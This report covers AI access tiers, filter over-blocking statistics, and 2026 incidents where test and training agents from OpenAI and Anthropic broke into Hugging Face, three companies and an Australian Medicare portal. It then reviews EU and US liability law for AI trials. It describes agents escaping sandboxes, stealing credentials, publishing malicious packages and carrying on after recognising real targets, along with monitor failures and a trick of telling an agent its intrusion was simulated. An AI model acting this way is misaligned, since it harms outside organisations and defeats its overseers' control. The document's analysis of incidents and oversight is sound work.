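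By November, Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction, from choosing partners itself to letting security teams and biologists apply to its verification programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists several models that approved security teams can use with fewer restrictions, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are also on general sale. Both companies now offer the public a strong model with filters and give approved applicants fewer filters.

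### What the filters cost honest users

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its figures indicate how many unnecessary blocks users of the earlier version faced. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Anthropic's own products. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those were the only two categories, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

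Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, more than half of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were safe to answer. Axios reported that Anthropic had already promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions when it released Fable 5.1 in September. If both biology figures measure the same thing, about 9 in 100 of the interruptions that Fable 5 users saw would remain. The people who benefited were probably asking ordinary questions about health or biology, because Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research.

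Even a very good classifier will mostly block honest users, because they make far more requests than malicious users do. Any filter that looks for something rare has this problem. In a hypothetical set of a million security questions, 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest makes 990 correct blocks and 19,980 mistaken ones, so 95% of its blocks are mistakes. If the developer cuts total blocks by 55% and still catches the same 990 malicious questions, nearly 90% of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

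Blocked users still get an answer from Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity or Opus 5 on biology. That may be good enough for someone fixing a simple fault. But a biologist who pays for Fable because she needs a stronger model gets the weaker one on the questions that matter to her, unless Anthropic accepts her application.

### Who gains and who waits

Large security companies have gained most clearly. OpenAI's May announcement includes endorsements from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk. Security vendors like these can build the less restricted models into their products, which passes some of the protection on to their customers. A start-up that competes with them has to pass the same checks with fewer staff and less of a reputation, and its rivals can sign up customers while it waits.

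The newer arrangements are still better for small organisations than Project Glasswing was in April. An independent researcher can join OpenAI's programme with an ID and a passkey, and doesn't need to maintain software that 100 million people depend on. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million generated, about two-thirds less than Mythos Preview. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Claude Security scan their code with Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme. They receive the findings but can't direct the model to attack anything, which seems a sensible way to spread the benefit.

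Government review also favours AI developers that have the resources for it. Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards before Fable 5 came out, and OpenAI's chief executive negotiated with cabinet members. A small company could do neither. But Anthropic still lost its best product for 19 days despite its size, and review in Washington doesn't slow a foreign developer that publishes its model's files. Stamos argued that if the administration wanted to beat China, blocking Fable 5 was about the dumbest thing it could do.

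Foreign users have the least control over what happens to them. The June directive treated a Canadian engineer in Seattle the same way as a foreigner abroad, whatever either had done. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls in place, the next order could cut off only foreigners, which would be less disruptive but would give Americans less reason to object. A hospital outside the United States that relies on an American model for its security now has to plan for losing access on a Friday evening.

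The safeguards also make it harder for independent researchers to measure the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers found that Fable 5 refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. If Fable would score 70% on a test and Opus 4.8 would score 40%, passing a fifth of the questions to Opus would produce a result of 64%, which is neither model's score. Anthropic's programming tool recorded each switch only in a separate log, so a tester could miss it.

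Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic now kept users' prompts for 30 days. A test loses its value if its questions reach a developer that might train on them. Government institutes can evaluate the restricted versions, but academics without an invitation have to rely on what the institutes and developers publish. So fewer outsiders can find faults the developer missed, as Brave did in Perplexity's browser.

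### Whether the tiers have reduced misuse

The companies' announcements offer no direct evidence that tiers have reduced attacks. OpenAI's February, April and May posts on Trusted Access for Cyber don't include the number of applicants rejected, members banned or attacks prevented. Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 suspension gives test results for its classifiers but not how often criminals tried to misuse the model.

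Those tests make some benefit plausible. If Fable 5 is no better at hacking than Opus 4.8, then attackers gained little from its release, and millions of people got a better model for everything else. Anthropic also reported finding no critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. That is encouraging, but the people who most want such a jailbreak would not report finding one.

Attackers can also use other tools, so strict vetting at one developer may simply send them to another. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August attackers turned the programming agent Cursor against seven companies by telling it that the intrusion was simulated. Other people try to copy the model by training their own on its answers, which can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says that this copying happens on an industrial scale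 and that its techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90% to 99%.

The benefit to defenders is somewhat easier to document. By April, OpenAI's tool Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious flaws, though the company doesn't say how many depended on trusted access. To show whether vetting works, OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the rates at which they suspend verified and ordinary accounts for misuse. They would have to allow for the closer monitoring of verified users, which could make them look worse even if they are safer.

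## Testing and internal use that affected outside organisations

A model can harm outsiders even when only its developer is using it, as METR argued in 2025. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that models they were running themselves had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were working as *agents*, which carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. Most were being tested for hacking ability, and at least one was probably still in training.

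### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the computer system behind Hugging Face's website, where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that could not solve their exercises got out of the test environment and searched other companies' services for the answers.

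An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. It had been publicly available since 9 July, but OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained login credentials for the site's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical account. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, relays that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with the exercises. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

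OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had gone beyond Hugging Face and used four people's accounts on four other services, two of them to store data or relay the attack. When reporters asked Altman on 29 July whether there could be more hacked systems, he said, "There could be, yeah."

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. It announced this on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI didn't know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

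OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when the agents were attacking its internal network. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that a day later the company asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them. The two companies had been investigating the same incident, and Hugging Face learned who was responsible nine days after the break-in began.

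### The warnings OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

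The agents kept going until they overloaded an internal system, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page outside analysis in August, but it didn't cover most of this period. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore know about OpenAI's decision of 27 June mainly from OpenAI itself.

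### What Hugging Face got afterwards

OpenAI had turned safeguards off so that its agents could attack at full strength. Hugging Face, the company they attacked, had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

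OpenAI later added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified defenders. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted more, and on 25 July asked for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI* reports that he chose to make these requests publicly rather than sue.

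OpenAI published a detailed report and wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", but its August summary of its response doesn't mention a payment. The company used 3 million hours of processor time on its own investigation. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, estimates the cost at $4 million to $15 million, most probably about $7 million. Delangue had asked for about 14 times the $7 million estimate.

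### Three organisations that Claude took for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into a total of three real organisations.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. An outside testing firm, Irregular, provided the environment. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the environment was connected to the internet.

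Opus 4.7 had the most serious effect. In four runs it attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site for programmers. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's network.

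The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Opus 4.7 had also recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

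All three models were being evaluated without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses for its public products. Opus 4.7 went on general sale in 2026, and Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, so a model could be available to customers and still be unsafe to test.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. It was still trying to reach the third on 30 July. Anthropic was helping the first two with repairs and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, though its announcement contains no apology or offer of compensation.

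### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicines. After a request for some of the data was refused, the agent went into an old portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs payments for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the agent copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. The statistics were aggregated, and the government believes the agent reached no personal data.

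OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing what its models had done in training, so the model was probably in training at the time. Services Australia had not reported the intrusion.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to date the access to 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI noticed the intrusion roughly 53 days later, on 11 August, and notified the government 30 days after that, on 10 September.

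Even then, OpenAI sent its message to a general address that researchers use to report flaws, and the email went unnoticed at first. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email, so OpenAI had already had a better opportunity to tell the government.

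OpenAI also published its long account of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, exactly halfway between finding the Medicare intrusion and reporting it. The summary it posted that day doesn't mention Australia. A company may need time to find out what an agent took, but it can tell a website's owner within a day or two that something happened and send the details later.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident unacceptable and complained to Altman. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in late September. The company apologised again in October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee, "We are sorry," according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

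OpenAI's agents had entered at least four Australian government sites, including those of Medicare and the New South Wales crime statistics office. OpenAI told the state government about the entry into the crime statistics site within 48 hours, and Kwon credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model uses the internet in an unexpected way.

### Why the victims waited so long

An affected organisation has to wait for the developer to notice what its model did and then for the developer to say so.

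| Who was affected | Access began | Developer noticed | Developer told them | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Organisation breached in April (Anthropic's tests) | April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 88 to 117 days |
| Services Australia | 19 June | 11 August | 10 September | 83 days |

Anthropic told the organisations within four days of finding the first evidence, but by then any organisation that Claude breached in April had waited about as long as Services Australia or longer. Most of each delay passed before the developer knew anything was wrong. Hugging Face had the shortest wait, largely because it caught the agents itself and published what it knew, which few small companies could have done. OpenAI could then compare the published information with its own findings.

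Occasional checks by staff would not have helped much. The six runs in Anthropic's review made up about 1 in 23,500 runs. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. A developer that tests on this scale needs software that checks every run as it happens.

Delangue told Forlini that he didn't understand why any leading developer wouldn't constantly monitor its agents' logs, which he called "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

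OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before that break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, so they had the benefit of hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the people who received one let the test continue.

### Faulty tests and realistic tests

The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes a dispute over whether the July intrusion showed a new kind of danger or an ordinary mistake. Delangue called it the first cyberattack by autonomous agents, while some security researchers blamed OpenAI for not properly isolating its test environment. If the researchers are right, OpenAI can fix its set-up and carry on testing, but if the danger comes from realistic testing itself, every developer has to accept some danger or learn less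 from its tests.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether fixing the problem would make the test less informative. Anthropic's live internet connection was plainly a fault, since nobody had meant Claude to have it and the test would have been just as informative without it. Giving the fictional company a real company's web address was a fault for the same reason. Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems it could attack.

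Anthropic points out that tests often include lifelike details, so a model can't conclude from a realistic target alone that it has left the simulation. Using obviously fake details would avoid this confusion but would make the test a worse measure of what a model could do to a real company.

To learn how dangerous a model is, developers also have to test what it can do without its usual safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when running with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The version under test can therefore be far more dangerous to outsiders than the version that millions of people use.

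But testers can measure a model's full ability while monitoring it. A monitor that only reads what the agents do and alerts staff wouldn't affect the result unless someone stopped the run. OpenAI was therefore at fault for not monitoring these tests, even if removing the other safeguards was justifiable.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of these may have no known solution. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. A test can only find the limit of a model's ability if it includes some tasks beyond that limit, but it doesn't need to keep an agent trying indefinitely. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

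The Medicare agent's case is the closest to an unavoidable risk, because the agent was doing ordinary research on real websites. A developer could train such agents on copies of websites, but the copies would not include every forgotten government portal. On real sites, the developer can only limit where the agent goes and monitor what it does. OpenAI's quick warning to New South Wales suggests that monitoring helps, but only after the agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't.

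### Who agreed to the risk

Developers defend these tests by arguing that finding a fault before release protects everyone who would otherwise encounter it. Anthropic writes that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a public model needs. Without such tests, companies would have to guess, and a wrong guess about a model like Mythos 5 could harm far more people than the owners of 15 systems.

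This defence fits the Hugging Face case badly. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, and the other model was already on sale, so the test could not protect the public from either before launch. The test may still help users of later models. For example, OpenAI says it has used the incident to train its next generation of models to distrust instructions from other agents.

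The companies' own statements further weaken the defence. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, and OpenAI says one of its production safeguards would have flagged many of its agents' dangerous actions. If so, customers probably would not have encountered the same behaviour in the released products. Outside organisations encountered it because the companies were testing without those safeguards.

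None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part. Anthropic's browser volunteers, by contrast, had read pages of warnings, and security firms get the owner's permission before attacking live systems. Hugging Face had to call in outside specialists and have staff work round the clock, at a time it hadn't chosen. Hugging Face and the maker of a widely used program that OpenAI's agents had exploited both learned about flaws that a criminal might have found later, but they could have paid testers to look for such flaws without an emergency.

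Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI, and how the attack differed from the Morris Worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. He also suggested that a similar attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. OpenAI did not intend the attack, which matters a lot in deciding whether it committed a crime, but Hugging Face's clean-up took as much work as it would have after a deliberate attack.

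Pre-release testing is still worth doing, because a developer that doesn't know what its model can do can't protect anyone from it. That justifies running dangerous tests in a closed and closely watched environment, but not leaving outsiders to bear the harm when the environment fails, especially since the developer gets most of the knowledge and later sells the product.

### Pauses and changes to testing

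OpenAI stopped all ExploitGym tests on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the internal model that had led the attack. On 18 August, it announced a broader pause, in which it had suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which *Path to Astra* says it restarted on 28 August.

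OpenAI lost research time during the pause. But it was also preparing for GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability it thought might be dangerous enough to need stronger controls anyway, so the pause can't be attributed entirely to concern for Hugging Face.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) notes that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with external cyber evaluations. It planned to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers' work more rigorously.

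OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning in every test or reinforcement-learning run where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas the test on 27 June had continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it.

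In September, days after the Australian intrusions became public, OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns, as Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* notes. The company had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

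In this case, testing served the purpose developers claim for it, since OpenAI found a fault and did not release the model to the public. But a model that exceeds its authority is also dangerous while its developer runs it, and the 2026 intrusions all happened during testing or training. Cancelling a release protects outsiders only if the developer also restricts its own use of the model.

### Australia's response

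Developers had been free to decide whether to disclose such intrusions. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring disclosure. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

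In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered after the Medicare intrusion. It plans mandatory safety standards, compulsory incident reporting and a regulator that can test models itself and impose penalties. The review also recommended a new offence for companies that fail to prevent their models from causing harm.

These measures will come too late to affect OpenAI's case. Head Topics reported that the company would probably face no consequences, and that Australian police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In September, ministers hoped to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, but by November Computertrends was reporting that the government would introduce it in 2027.

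The government has not said how quickly companies will have to report, though those that report on time should receive some protection from penalties. If the limit were three days from discovery, Services Australia would have heard after about 56 days instead of 83. An organisation that Claude breached in April would have heard at most a day sooner. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company little reason to look for intrusions, so the regulator would need to require developers to monitor their models as they run.

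## Who is legally answerable for harm during a trial

Australia is still writing its rules on harm from AI testing. The European Union has some in its AI Act of 2024, but they mostly govern what a developer must do before and during a test. Anyone seeking compensation afterwards has to rely on other laws, which protect some victims much better than others.

### What the AI Act exempts

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer places an AI system on the market or puts it into service. *Placing on the market* means supplying the system in the EU for the first time as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. *Putting into service* means supplying it for first use, to a customer or for the developer's own purposes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left this exemption unchanged.

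The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer that runs a hiring tool on last year's applications is exempt, but one that runs it on this week's applicants must follow the Act's testing rules.

Tests that are exempt from the EU AI Act must still comply with other EU law. For example, data protection law still applies if a developer misuses personal data in a laboratory. The exemption ends once the work leads to a product on the market, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph) in the Act.

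### The conditions for a real-world test

Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, education, critical infrastructure and deciding who gets welfare benefits. The 2026 amendments extended Article 60 to AI in some products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys. They also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow similar tests of AI in another group of products, including vehicles and aircraft.

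*Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, sets out the main conditions in Article 60.

| Condition | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Plan | Send a testing plan to the national regulator and get its approval |
| Registration | Enter the test in a non-public part of an EU database, except for critical infrastructure |
| Time limit | Finish within six months, or 12 with an extension |
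| Consent | Get free and informed consent from the people who take part |
| Reversibility | Make sure people can reverse or disregard what the system decides or recommends |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger |

A test that meets all the conditions doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The developer can therefore try a high-risk system on real people before completing the safety checks required for a finished product. A developer that breaks a condition loses that protection. For now, losing it may have little effect, because the 2026 amendments postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems.

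Some of the conditions are weaker than they look. If the regulator doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the trial as approved, unless national law provides otherwise. The register isn't public, so someone who suspects that a trial has affected them can't look it up there.

Allowing only tests whose results can be undone probably does the most to limit harm. An employer can reconsider an applicant the software rejected, but Amsterdam could not have undone a home visit that followed a wrong flag from Smart Check.

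### Consent as a legal duty

The EU AI Act requires people's consent to take part in testing because it could affect them (Recital 141). Under Article 61, the developer must explain the test's purpose, conditions and possible inconvenience, and the participants' rights. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and can have their personal data deleted.

People who consent to a test keep their right to compensation, and WilmerHale notes that the developer remains liable for damage during the test. Anthropic's volunteers gave a weaker form of consent, since they accepted the risks of the browser preview and a low limit on compensation in the same contract.

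If Amsterdam ran its live pilot as an Article 60 test today, it would probably have to ask each welfare applicant for consent first. This would protect applicants but make the trial less informative, because those with something to hide would be most likely to refuse. The city could avoid this by scoring applications without acting on the scores, as it did in its first test.

Consent also has to be freely given, which is doubtful when an employer asks its own staff. A worker may fear that refusing will look uncooperative, even though the law forbids any penalty. It is safest if someone other than the worker's manager asks, and the manager does not learn who refused.

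The Act defines the *subject* of a test as a person who takes part in it. Applicants assessed by a hiring tool are subjects, but a former colleague named in an applicant's reference probably isn't. The consent rules therefore protect many people who had no say in earlier pilots, but they don't cover people whom a trial affects only indirectly.

### Previews of general-purpose models

These rules don't apply to most previews of general-purpose models. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for, so a chatbot or browser agent doesn't qualify just because it is new or powerful. The Act leaves open whether a developer can use the real-world testing regime outside a sandbox for a system that isn't high-risk.

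A preview offered to EU customers probably no longer counts as testing under the Act. The Act sets no minimum number of users for placing a product on the market and makes no exception for products labelled "beta". A company that supplies its agent to 1,000 subscribers is doing so commercially, even if it calls them testers.

The developer then has the ordinary obligations for whatever it has supplied. For the most capable general-purpose models, these include assessing and reducing *systemic risks*, such as large-scale cyberattacks, throughout the model's life. But the developer doesn't need individual consent from participants, and the six-month limit doesn't apply.

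The law is less clear when a developer uses a model only internally. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Act covers much of this use, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's "own use in the Union". On this reading, a model is exempt while its developer is testing it, but not once employees use it for their work. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, acknowledges that the question remains open.

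One obstacle is a separate exemption for systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. An AI company could argue that this exemption covers a model that helps its staff design the next one. Pistillo replies that research must be the system's sole purpose, so a model that also does the company's legal or personnel work would not qualify.

The words "in the Union" may matter more, because a company whose staff use a model in San Francisco isn't obviously using it in the EU. Pistillo also considers a rule that covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, which could apply to some of this work. The hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in would probably be exempt even on his reading, since OpenAI was still testing the models' abilities and did not intend to run a real-world test.

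### Inside a regulatory sandbox

A *regulatory sandbox* is a programme in which a developer tests a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Each EU country must have one, either its own or one shared with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, developers in a regulatory sandbox remain liable for any damage the experiment does to third parties. But they don't face administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith. If regulators responsible for other laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance, the developer is also exempt from fines under those laws.

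Waiving fines during a trial but keeping liability for damages is sensible, because fines go to the state and damages go to the person who was hurt. Waiving fines encourages developers to show regulators their problems early. If liability were removed too, victims would have to bear the losses caused by the trial.

Some legal scholars worry that liability will keep developers out of sandboxes, and suggest insurance as a remedy. It is also uncertain how much an agreed plan helps a developer in court. If a victim must prove carelessness, the developer could argue that it did what the regulator had approved. A court might accept that or decide that the plan was only the minimum required.

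Sandboxes are more transparent than other real-world tests. National regulators must publish annual reports on them, or summaries of those reports, and the full reports must cover incidents. The detailed report on a single project becomes public only if both the developer and the regulator agree.

### Product liability and software

People in the EU will often have their best claim under the 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products*, which replaces a 1985 law. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

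The directive treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. It also covers products that a company supplies free as part of its business, so a preview isn't excluded just for being free.

Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination |
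| Damage to property, unless its owner used it only for work | Damage to property used only for work |
| Loss or corruption of private data | Loss or corruption of data used for work, even partly |
| Financial losses that follow from the damage above | Purely financial losses |
| | Leaks of personal data and other breaches of privacy |

Someone whose mental health collapsed after a chatbot encouraged their delusions could have a claim under the directive if a doctor confirmed the illness and a court found the chatbot defective. The accountant's clients could not claim under it if a browser agent leaked their passports, though data protection law might help them. Hugging Face could not claim under it either, because it is a company.

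The new rules do not cover the trials held in 2025 and most of 2026. But a large enough software update after 9 December 2026 could count as a new product, which might bring an older AI system under the rules.

### Whether a beta can be defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive has no special standard for betas, so courts will have to decide how much the "beta" label matters.

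Developers can argue that labelling a release a preview matters a good deal, because courts must consider how a company presents a product and who it is meant for, and people who join a preview know that it is unfinished. But under the EU directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The test is what the public at large may expect, not what one volunteer agreed to. A court might well accept that people expect a beta to crash more often, but probably not that they expect it to delete their family photographs.

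Liability could also depend on whether the trial put the product on the market. Under the AI Act, a proper real-world test doesn't count as doing so, but that rule applies only to that Act. The directive has its own definition, which includes "any supply" for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A preview for paying subscribers almost certainly meets it. A free test with a few chosen volunteers is less certain to, though the definition doesn't depend on the number of users.

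Developers aren't liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, though member states can restrict this defence for some products. It would rarely help with a fault that the developer had already measured, as Anthropic had with prompt injection in its browser agent.

A developer could not reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who planted hidden instructions. If the product was defective because it was vulnerable to them, the developer owes the full amount. Its liability can fall if the injured person was careless, for instance by not installing an update.

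When a case is so technical that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely. The developer can try to rebut that presumption. Releasing an improved version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. If it did, developers would have a reason not to fix problems found during a preview.

### What a contract can move

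Preview participants usually accept terms that limit what they can claim from the developer, as Anthropic's volunteers did. These terms govern how the developer and the participant divide a loss, but they don't bind anyone else.

A *warranty disclaimer* stops participants from claiming that the product didn't work as well as they had hoped. A *liability cap* limits what they can recover if the product causes damage. A clause on *data use* lets the developer keep or learn from what participants enter, but participants can't give away rights over their customers' information.

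An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's loss, here the loss from a third party's successful claim. Suppose the participant has agreed to indemnify the developer, and a stranger wins €50,000 from the developer. The developer must still pay the stranger, but can then demand the money from the participant. If the participant is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss. An indemnity is therefore worth most when the participant is a large company, but a large company also has lawyers who can negotiate to remove it.

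EU product liability law limits these clauses further. The directive prohibits any contract that excludes or caps a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. It does allow a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to reclaim damages from that company. The victim can still claim in full from either company.

A business that joins a trial should ask who pays if the system harms its customers, because the liability cap in the developer's terms won't protect the business from their claims. A developer and another organisation that run an Article 60 test together already have to agree on their roles and responsibilities.

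### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's testing rules, so most disputes over a trial would fall under *tort law*, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan argues that *negligence* should be the main basis for liability for general-purpose models. To prove negligence, a victim has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm.

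American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm and $L$ the size of the loss.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying $50,000 worth of each user's records, and a confirmation step that would prevent this costs $20,000 to build. In a trial with 100 users, the expected loss is $5,000, so a developer could reasonably start without the step. With 10,000 users, the expected loss is $500,000, and leaving the step out would be negligent. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a small trial can justify less protection for the same reason, even though a participant whose records are destroyed still loses $50,000.

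A developer also learns about risks during a trial, which makes later carelessness easier to prove. If a preview user reports that the agent deleted her files, the company can't claim that the same harm to a later user was unforeseeable. An alarm that staff saw and dismissed, like OpenAI's in June 2026, would be useful evidence for a claimant.

Ramakrishnan sees a serious weakness in relying on lawsuits. Society depends on developers to investigate risks and disclose what they find, but fear of liability can discourage them from doing either. A developer that never looks for a fault leaves less evidence that it knew about it. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants regulation before release, with government bodies or independent experts making sure that developers investigate properly.

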